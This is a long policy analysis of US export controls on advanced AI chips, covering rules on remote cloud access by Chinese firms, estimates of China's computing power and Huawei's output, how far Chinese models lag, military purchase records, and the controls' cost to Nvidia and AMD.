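According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in an advisory opinion of January 2009 that providing computing capacity, as cloud providers do, is not subject to the EAR. It repeated this view in 2014. BIS reasoned similarly that an American company could let a foreign customer run a program on its server without exporting anything, as long as the customer couldn't download the program. BIS wrote both opinions years before it controlled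 any AI chip.

### The rentals that US law already reached

A few rules did apply to rentals, mostly when the customer had a dangerous purpose. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a policy statement about training AI models for companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A seller might need a licence to ship chips to a foreign cloud provider if the seller knew the provider would use them to train such a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that already had the chips might need a licence to switch them to that work, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer.

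The statement also covered US persons, including American citizens working for foreign companies. An American engineer at a Malaysian data centre could need a licence just to help with the training.

Whether these rules applied depended on what the seller, landlord or engineer knew about the model's purpose. A Chinese laboratory training a general-purpose chatbot would not normally have broken them, even though the army might later use the chatbot.

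In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to send chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, whatever the destination. But it did not tell genuine data-centre operators that otherwise complied with the EAR to stop their existing operations. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to install Nvidia chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company there.

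### What changed in November 2026

The rule of 19 November narrowed this gap. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental, so anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so 333 of them fall just under the limit.

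The rule applies in every foreign country, including close allies such as Japan. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator has to get the licence. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several of them. The customer could still rent 300 B200s from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well for running copies of a finished model.

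*Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, an article in The Information, had reported that the rule would prevent Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in other countries, citing two people familiar with the process. Under the published rule, which is milder, BIS considers applications for remote access case by case, whereas it presumes it will refuse a Chinese company that wants the same chips for its own data centre abroad. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users, on the grounds that they pose less of a threat.

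Data-centre operators that already had large Chinese customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could be a bigger threat than a fine to an operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The rule does not cover chips in the United States, so a Chinese laboratory can still rent those without a licence unless one of the older restrictions applies.

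The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge, because BIS has to treat it as an in-country transfer when a cloud provider takes on a new Chinese customer. The provider could reply that it is renting out computing power as it did before, which BIS used to say it did not regulate. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

### What Congress would add

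The US Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling cloud access to chips by adding remote access to the activities that ECRA covers. As introduced in April 2025, the bill defined this as access by a foreign person, over the internet or another network, to an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. That definition would cover a laboratory in Beijing using a data centre in Texas or Malaysia. It would also cover customers outside China, such as a German university.

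The House amended the bill before passing it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler of New York, brought it up under suspension of the rules, as the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows. This procedure limits debate but requires a two-thirds majority.

The bill would let BIS require licences and punish violations, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). BIS could choose not to use these powers. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the controls would depend on a finding that the use of an item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. They would not depend on a set amount of computing power, so BIS would decide which customers need a licence and how much they can rent without one.

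The negotiated defence bill of 8 December goes further on this point. It would direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. They described the requirement in one sentence, without giving a threshold or specifying which cloud providers or customers it would bind. These details matter more than the requirement itself, because if the bill leaves them to Commerce, the department might be able to comply by keeping the November rule, and a later administration could raise the limit from 12 million TPP to a billion without asking Congress.

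### Ten thousand chips for three months

In this example, a laboratory based in Beijing rents 10,000 B200s from a Malaysian-owned data centre for 90 days to train a commercial language model. The AI OVERWATCH Act restricts these chips, so BIS would have to refuse a licence to sell them to the laboratory.

Their combined TPP is 10,000 × 36,000 = 360 million, or 30 times the November rule's limit. Each chip can perform 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds:

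4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 10,000 × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a well-run training job might achieve 40% of this, or about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model of December 2024 imply that its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Without owning any chips, the laboratory could therefore do roughly 40 times as much computing in three months.

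| Rule | What the landlord would have to do |
|---|---|
| EAR before 19 November 2026 | Nothing for a commercial model; possibly get a licence if it knew the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction |
| November 2026 rule | Get a licence, which BIS would consider case by case |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) | Nothing, because the buyer of the chips is Malaysian |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nothing until BIS used its new power to write a rule |
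| Negotiated defence bill | Follow whatever licence requirement Commerce issued |

Since November, the landlord would usually also need a licence to import the chips into Malaysia, whoever its customers were.

The November rule limits computing speed, not how long the chips are rented. A customer that rented 333 B200s for a year would get as much computing as one that rented 10,000 for 12 days, but only the second customer's cloud provider would need a licence. Limiting speed makes some sense, because a laboratory racing to build a model wants it soon, and with 333 chips the 90-day job would take more than seven years.

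The 90-day transition period is harder to defend. If the rental had begun on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, the laboratory could have finished its training just before the period ended, then downloaded the model's weights to its home country. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the unpublished weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but BIS never enforced it.

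### How much computing Chinese companies rent

Nobody has published a reliable total. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) pointed out that BIS gave no figure when it issued the November rule. The best evidence comes from press reports on individual deals.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held training data that would have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers' company had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia, which would contain about 2,400 chips at eight per server. In November the newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres.

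The Financial Times reported in December 2025 on a larger deal in Japan, in which Tencent had contracted for most of the 15,000 Blackwell chips in a data centre near Osaka. If they were B200s, all 15,000 would have a combined TPP of 540 million, equal to about 34,000 H200s. That would be more than a third of the computing power of the H200s that Nvidia seems to have sold to China in its latest reported quarter.

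The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, could be larger still. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware, but that figure doesn't show how much of the hardware Chinese customers rented.

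These reports show that renting was a normal way for China's largest technology companies to use chips they could not buy, though they are not enough to estimate the size of the whole market. Most of the deals appear to have been legal at the time, so the companies had little reason to turn to smugglers for the same computing power.

### Whether a ban on sales means much without one on rental

FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which supports tighter rules, calls cloud access to chips a dangerous loophole. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who also supports tighter rules, said China should not be able to dodge export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

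They are largely right about training commercial models. A rented B200 does the same arithmetic as one a laboratory owns, and the laboratory keeps the finished model. The argument is weaker for secret military work, because an army would be reckless to put its intelligence files on a foreign company's servers, which an American engineer might maintain. But the army could still use a model that a commercial laboratory had trained abroad.

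The case for allowing rental, which cloud companies have an obvious interest in making, is that the provider keeps control of the chips. It knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and can cut the customer off. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments could have cloud providers keep records, verify customers and enforce rules. BIS has no such power over an H200 in Shanghai. A buyer also gets much more computing than a renter. Ten thousand chips rented for three months do a twentieth of the work they would do over five years if the customer owned them.

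A cloud provider's ability to cut off a customer is most useful when the customer needs the chips every day, for example to answer questions from millions of users. It is much less useful against a laboratory that needs them only for a single three-month training run. The provider would have to discover the problem before the run ended, because afterwards it could switch off the machines but could not take back the model.

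How well supervision works also depends on who does it. Microsoft or Amazon would risk a great deal by hiding a forbidden customer from the US government. A small data-centre company that gets most of its income from one Chinese customer has an incentive to hide it, and if the suspicions about Megaspeed are right, it was selling access it should have been policing. Requiring licences for large rentals, with easier approval for providers that have a good record and submit to outside audits, would keep most of the benefit of supervision. The November rule's case-by-case review would allow this, but BIS would have to vet providers much more carefully than it vetted H200 buyers.

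### Knowing who the customer is

A company that rents out chips can find out who pays the bill more easily than who uses the chips. A laboratory in Beijing could rent them through a new subsidiary in Singapore, or from a reseller that had rented them from the data centre. The November rule covers indirect access, and it requires data centres and chip exporters to look into their customers' ownership. But whether the company renting out the chips needs a licence depends on what it knows, so if it asked reasonable questions and received convincing but false answers, it might not have broken the rule.

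A cloud company should be able to afford a proper investigation of a large customer, though, including where its money comes from and where its engineers work. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, the laboratory's bill would come to about $65 million, and even a customer just under the limit, with 333 chips, would pay nearly $9 million a year. A cloud company with thousands of small customers can't investigate them all this way, but it can look for groups of accounts that share payment details or work on the same job.

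How the customer uses the chips is harder to check. The exemption for recommender systems is an obvious problem because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model, and ByteDance has every reason to do both. The cloud provider can see how much power the machines draw and how heavily they communicate, which may reveal a large training run, but recommender systems need training too. Inspecting the customer's data or code would settle the question, but no serious business would rent from a provider that did so routinely. BIS could instead require customers who claim the exemption to accept an independent audit.

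American cloud companies may also hesitate to report a customer they only suspect. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring them to verify foreign customers and report large training runs, but it left office without completing the rule. The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would allow providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily. Gottheimer said this would give them "legal clarity". That would help an honest company that has noticed suspicious activity, but a provider that would rather not know who its customers are could choose not to report anything.

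## Judging whether the controls hold China back

US officials hope that chip controls will leave China with less computing power and therefore weaker AI models, and that its armed forces will gain less from AI as a result. No administration has said how much less would be enough. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, but no measurement can show whether a lead is as large as possible.

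Researchers can estimate China's stock of chips and its yearly production reasonably well. They can also test its published models, although a model may be weak for reasons other than a shortage of chips. Public evidence on military use is scarce.

### China's share of the world's computing power

To add up different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as 1, a B200 as 2.3 and Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, as about 0.5. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, both use this unit. It leaves out memory, networking and software, so it probably overstates Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's software is more mature.

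According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Epoch started from estimates of each manufacturer's chip sales and divided the chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' reports. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, so Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million.

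That count leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding the institute's median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would bring China to about 1.7 million, or 8% to 9%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly estimates from customs records that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

China's own figures are in the same range. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a total of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision for June 2025, announced at a Chinese industry conference. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at that precision, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. The agreement may be partly luck, since it is unclear which chips the Chinese total includes. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified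 systems and China discloses little.

Individual sites show the same gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a country has to keep buying quickly just to hold its share.

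### What Huawei can make

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million much more powerful ones. Huawei's total computing power would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. With Epoch's highest estimate for Huawei and its lowest for Nvidia, the share would still be only 6%.

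Epoch based this estimate on the supply of memory, because memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. The H100-equivalents in the last column are approximate figures derived from Epoch's chip counts.

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not high-bandwidth | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
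| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40% of Huawei's output in 2026 depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before US controls took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

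Recent news supports the idea of a memory shortage. In November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing high-bandwidth memory in volume, so Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may be too high. Chinese chip companies were paying several times the international price on the grey market, according to *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026). In December, Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own memory, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei's researchers plan to present a custom memory design in February, but the company would still need a factory to make it.

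Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and other public estimates went no higher than 400,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, collects these figures and also tests an assumption of 800,000, which McGuire considered very aggressive. Epoch later arrived at the same number. If Epoch is right, the Commerce Department's figure was a quarter of the true one.

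McGuire's conclusion holds despite the error, because he calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025. Much of Huawei's output that year was also made with foreign parts. TSMC had made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls, and a teardown of the 910C found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Projections to 2030 are much less certain. In Epoch's optimistic case, China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. More memory alone would not close the gap, because by 2028 Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte.

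### Chipmaking tools and the MATCH Act

A ban on selling chips to China achieves little if Chinese factories can make equally good ones. They can't at present, mainly because they lack the best lithography machines. SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, has to use an older type and expose the same layer several times to print fine features. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

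Each extra step can introduce a defect, and large dies are the most likely to have one. Epoch gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip, 70% of which work. With the same number of defects per unit of area, only 18% of the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 910C would work, compared with 35% of 400 mm² dies. That probably explains why Huawei used two dies of about 400 mm² in the newer 950, which made it weaker than the 910C at arithmetic but easier to produce.

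The MATCH Act, one of the three chip measures in the defence bill, is meant to keep Chinese factories at this disadvantage. Under the Senate version, as described by Roll Call, the Commerce and State Departments would work with allied governments to stop their companies from supplying certain tools to chipmakers in adversary countries. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's companies. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the softened version would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today.

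The present rules have gaps of this kind. Huawei hopes to make up for SMIC's older process by stacking one layer of logic on another. It doesn't plan to do this in an AI chip until 2030, but the controls don't cover most of the bonding machines it needs. US rules restrict the American company Lam Research's machines for etching vertical channels through the silicon, a step in stacking, but not those of its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron.

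Controls on tools take effect more slowly than controls on chips, because machines already in Chinese factories keep running. Servicing those machines is therefore important, and the original bill covered it. Part of the burden falls on allies, which explains the Dutch government's objections on behalf of ASML. American industry groups also argued in September that the bill would harm diplomacy. Still, someone who wants a lasting lead should probably care more about this measure than about the terms for selling H200s, because a lithography machine can make chips for decades, while China can use up a shipment of chips within a few years.

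### What American chips would add

McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make in any single year before 2028 or 2029. At the 2026 production rate in Epoch's later figures, Huawei would need more than three years to make that much.

BIS approved far fewer, about 880,000 chips including AMD's. Even if each counted as only one H100, their computing power would match that of Huawei's entire output for 2026, so the approvals could have roughly doubled China's supply of new computing power for the year. But Nvidia seems to have delivered about 89,000 H200s in its latest quarter, equal to about a tenth of Huawei's annual output.

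Blackwell sales would have a larger effect. The same number of B200s would add about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Huawei can make in 2026. On these numbers, the 18-month Blackwell ban in the defence bill matters more than the conditions on H200 licences, if Beijing would let its companies buy the chips.

One of McGuire's comparisons is already out of date. In December 2025 he calculated that a Chinese company with 750,000 H200s could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating. Colossus 2, now the largest, has the equivalent of more than 1.1 million H100s, so the Chinese site would be about two-thirds as powerful.

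### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. It scored the best public American and Chinese models on the same set of tests, then compared when each country's models reached a given level of ability. Epoch AI had estimated in January that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The two estimates use different tests, but they give no sign that the lag has grown much, even though America's lead in computing power has grown.

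An average can hide larger gaps in particular skills. Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest leading models on tests of hacking ability. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so they could understate the American lead.

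DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the most detailed account of the shortage from inside China when he spoke to investors in May 2026. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he said, according to minutes quoted in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang). He said DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series Nvidia chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that he put China's AI industry six to 18 months behind.

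DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are genuine, and Bloomberg had not verified them when it covered the leak (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). But institutions that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript to two Chinese reporters (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

Liang Wenfeng was asking investors for money, much of it for chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. Besides export controls, he blamed China's lower investment in AI, and said DeepSeek could not have afforded to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it had spent all its new funding on computing. Looser controls would have let DeepSeek buy better chips with that money, but it would still have had far less to spend than its American rivals.

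### Getting more from each chip

DeepSeek claims results comparable to those of leading American companies with about a twentieth of their computing power. Part of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each word or piece of a word. A common approximation for the computing needed to train a model is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × pieces of text in the training data

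Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion at a time, and its training data contained 35 trillion pieces of text. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, worked out the total:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

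If Meituan's model had used all its parameters for every token, training would have taken 33 times as much computing. Meituan has not published how long the training run took, but analysts estimate about 33 days and judge the company's account technically plausible.

LongCat is good evidence that China can train a large model without Nvidia, but weaker evidence that China can keep up that way, because independent tests rank LongCat with smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia, even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

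Huawei's chips lag further behind Nvidia's in training models than in running them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Nvidia's GB300 does eight to ten times as much training as a Huawei 910C or 950DT, but only about three times as much work as a 950DT when running a finished model. Fifty thousand 950DTs could train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. The final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing a new model needs, because a laboratory first has to try out many designs, and it can try fewer of them with fewer chips.

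Efficiency gains don't necessarily close the gap between China and the United States. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and American laboratories can apply them to many more chips. But if the main worry is a specific ability, such as helping to design a weapon, efficiency matters a great deal, because China needs only to develop that ability, even if the United States did so first.

Scarcity may have encouraged these savings. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argued that a shortage of chips probably prompted many of the techniques that Chinese laboratories now share with the world. That is plausible, though American companies also have strong reasons to save computing power, since they spend so much on it.

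### What purchase records show about the military

Public records show that Chinese military units have wanted American chips, but they don't show how much the units use them now. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched thousands of Chinese military purchase records from 2020. They could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. At the time, Nvidia could sell most of its chips to China freely.

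Reuters reviewed tenders issued after the 2022 controls and reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought or sought small numbers of banned Nvidia chips. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which the United States had blacklisted for helping China's military, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a model. The sellers were little-known Chinese suppliers, not Nvidia or its approved retailers.

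Nvidia has said that the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, Roll Call reported. That may be true of direct sales, but if purchases from resellers count, it is hard to reconcile with the 2020 records.

Orders this small are a poor test of the controls. Limiting the total supply of chips to China can slow the training of the largest models, but it will rarely stop a university from finding six chips. The army also doesn't need to train its own models. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. If the controls weaken the Chinese military, they probably do so mainly by making China's commercial models worse.

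Secrecy limits all of this evidence. Chinese military bodies publish only some of their tenders and often leave out the details, and they have had more reason to hide American chips since 2022. A fall in public orders could mean that the controls are working or that buyers are being more careful.

### Whether bans build up Huawei

Supporters of tight controls argue that a shortage of computing power limits what Chinese laboratories can do, and that American chips would fill a gap China can't fill itself. Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who use its chips also build on its software, and that a ban sends them and their money to Huawei. Jensen Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. According to McGuire, the Trump administration approved H200 sales partly out of concern about Huawei's rise.

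Each argument implies some things that observers can check.

| Prediction | Side | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese output stays far below American | Security | Correct, though output beat early estimates |
| Chinese companies will take any strong chip they are allowed | Security | Mostly wrong so far, because Beijing held back purchases |
| Chinese models fall further behind | Security | No clear trend |
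| Huawei gains when Nvidia can't sell | Nvidia | Correct |
| Chinese developers leave Nvidia's software | Nvidia | Partly correct |
| Renewed American sales slow Huawei | Nvidia | Untested, because few H200s have arrived |

Nvidia's best evidence is Huawei's order book. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that the company expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Nvidia had supplied 90% of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and Huang has since put its share of the market at zero. (Nvidia's later H200 sales mean it is no longer quite that low.)

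But Huawei can't make enough chips to meet all that demand. The 910C had sold out by August 2026, and *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. IFP, a Washington think tank that supports controls, says Huawei also has few chips to sell abroad. It adds that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips in any case, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure.

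Beijing's behaviour since the H200 approvals supports this reply. China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before 2022, and it kept restricting purchases of American chips after Washington approved the H200, which is more powerful than the H20. The continued restrictions also count against McGuire's claim that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", most likely meant to win approval for stronger chips. However, H200 sales rose in the autumn, which suggests that Beijing's resistance may be softening.

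Nvidia's argument is more convincing about software than about hardware. Money from customers can't buy Huawei the lithography machines whose sale allied governments block, though it can pay for memory factories, and Chinese buyers are already supporting the memory industry. ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, China's largest memory maker, though much of that may be for ordinary memory. To improve its software, Huawei mainly needs demanding users who find its faults, and a ban provides them. DeepSeek has been adapting its models to Huawei's chips using its own programming language, which reduces its reliance on Nvidia. But both DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

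Both arguments can be true, because a ban could leave China short of chips this decade and give it a stronger supplier in the next. Someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive should accept that trade-off. There is more reason to worry about Huawei if the contest will last decades, but the case for selling would still require evidence that chip sales to China can slow Huawei, which Nvidia has not yet provided.

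### Why no study isolates the effect of the controls

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how much computing power China would have had without them. Before the controls, China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. As a crude estimate, if Chinese companies had bought a fifth of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, they would have received about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, five times Huawei's output.

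That assumes they could have paid for the chips. McGuire found that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese rivals, and he attributed the difference mainly to the controls. But Chinese AI companies also earn much less. The six leading ones have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of chips could be holding down their sales, or weak sales could be holding down their spending on chips. The spending and revenue totals can't show how much each effect contributes.

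There is also no comparison group, since every laboratory in China faces the same controls. Some rent chips abroad and others rely on stockpiles or smugglers, so a researcher could in principle compare laboratories with good and poor access, but the laboratories don't publish how many chips they use. The rules have also changed so often that few models were clearly developed under a single version. A model released in 2026 may have been trained on a mix of chips bought in 2023, chips rented in Malaysia and chips from Huawei.

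Chinese models can also improve by learning from American ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If that practice is common, a lag of eight months is weaker evidence about China's supply of chips, because American progress helps Chinese models catch up.

The published estimates are less independent than they look. McGuire and Epoch both rely on figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis and on the plans that Huawei and Nvidia have published. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged China's memory production, other forecasts will probably share the mistake.

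The effect of the proposed ban on Blackwell chips would also be hard to isolate, because Beijing could change its own limits on American chips during the same 18 months and Chinese memory production should be rising. Researchers could judge the controls better if Chinese laboratories reported the computing used to train each model, as DeepSeek did for V3, but a laboratory that uses smuggled chips has a strong reason not to.

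## Judging what the controls cost American firms

The licence rules have cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales to China, yet its yearly revenue has grown more than tenfold since they began. That growth doesn't show that the rules cost Nvidia little, because its revenue might have grown faster without them. But not every lost sale is a cost of the rules, because Beijing stopped some of the sales itself and other customers were waiting for many of the chips.

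### What the companies' accounts show

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 mostly covers calendar 2025. The controls began in fiscal 2023.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue | China, with Hong Kong | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | 13% |
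| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Nvidia sold more to China under the controls than before them, but the rest of its business grew much faster. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because Nvidia had by then begun sorting customers by where they are headquartered, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). A Chinese server maker now counts as a Chinese customer even if its servers go to Germany.

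If China had still accounted for 21% of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2026, with sales elsewhere unchanged, Chinese customers would have bought about $52 billion, or $32 billion more than they did. In August 2025, Jensen Huang told analysts that China would be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if it could sell competitive products there. Both figures depend on Nvidia being able to make the extra chips and Beijing letting them in, so they are high-end estimates.

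Nvidia's executive pay plan provides another estimate. After the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, the plan's most ambitious revenue goal for the year fell automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion, The Energy Mag reported. That suggests Nvidia estimated the possible loss at around $30 billion. The company took in $215.9 billion that year, more than the original goal.

The H20 rule did the most visible damage. Nvidia (2025) told investors that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the rule took effect partway through the quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. A $4.5 billion charge for leftover H20 stock and supplies cut its gross margin from 71.3% to 61%. Adding this charge to the lost sales would overstate the damage, because Nvidia would have had to spend much of that money to make the chips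 anyway.

AMD lost less: it took a charge of about $800 million on its MI308 chips and expected to lose $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025, roughly 4% of that year's total. It reversed some of the charge after selling about $390 million of the chips to China in the last quarter of 2025. Its data-centre revenue has since reached $8.5 billion a quarter, up 97% in a year (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026). The company expects total revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Radar Digital, *AMD*, 2026).

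### Beijing's own limits and its retaliation

China has restricted purchases of American chips and exports of minerals that chipmakers need. Much of what is known about the purchase limits comes from press reports, because Beijing often does not publish its instructions to companies.

- May 2023: China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, the American memory maker.
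- August 2023: Exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optical equipment, began to need a Chinese licence.
- December 2024: China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after Washington expanded its chip controls. Within a week it also opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia.
- April 2025: China required licences for seven rare earth elements and magnets made with them, in response to American tariffs.
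- August 2025: Officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.
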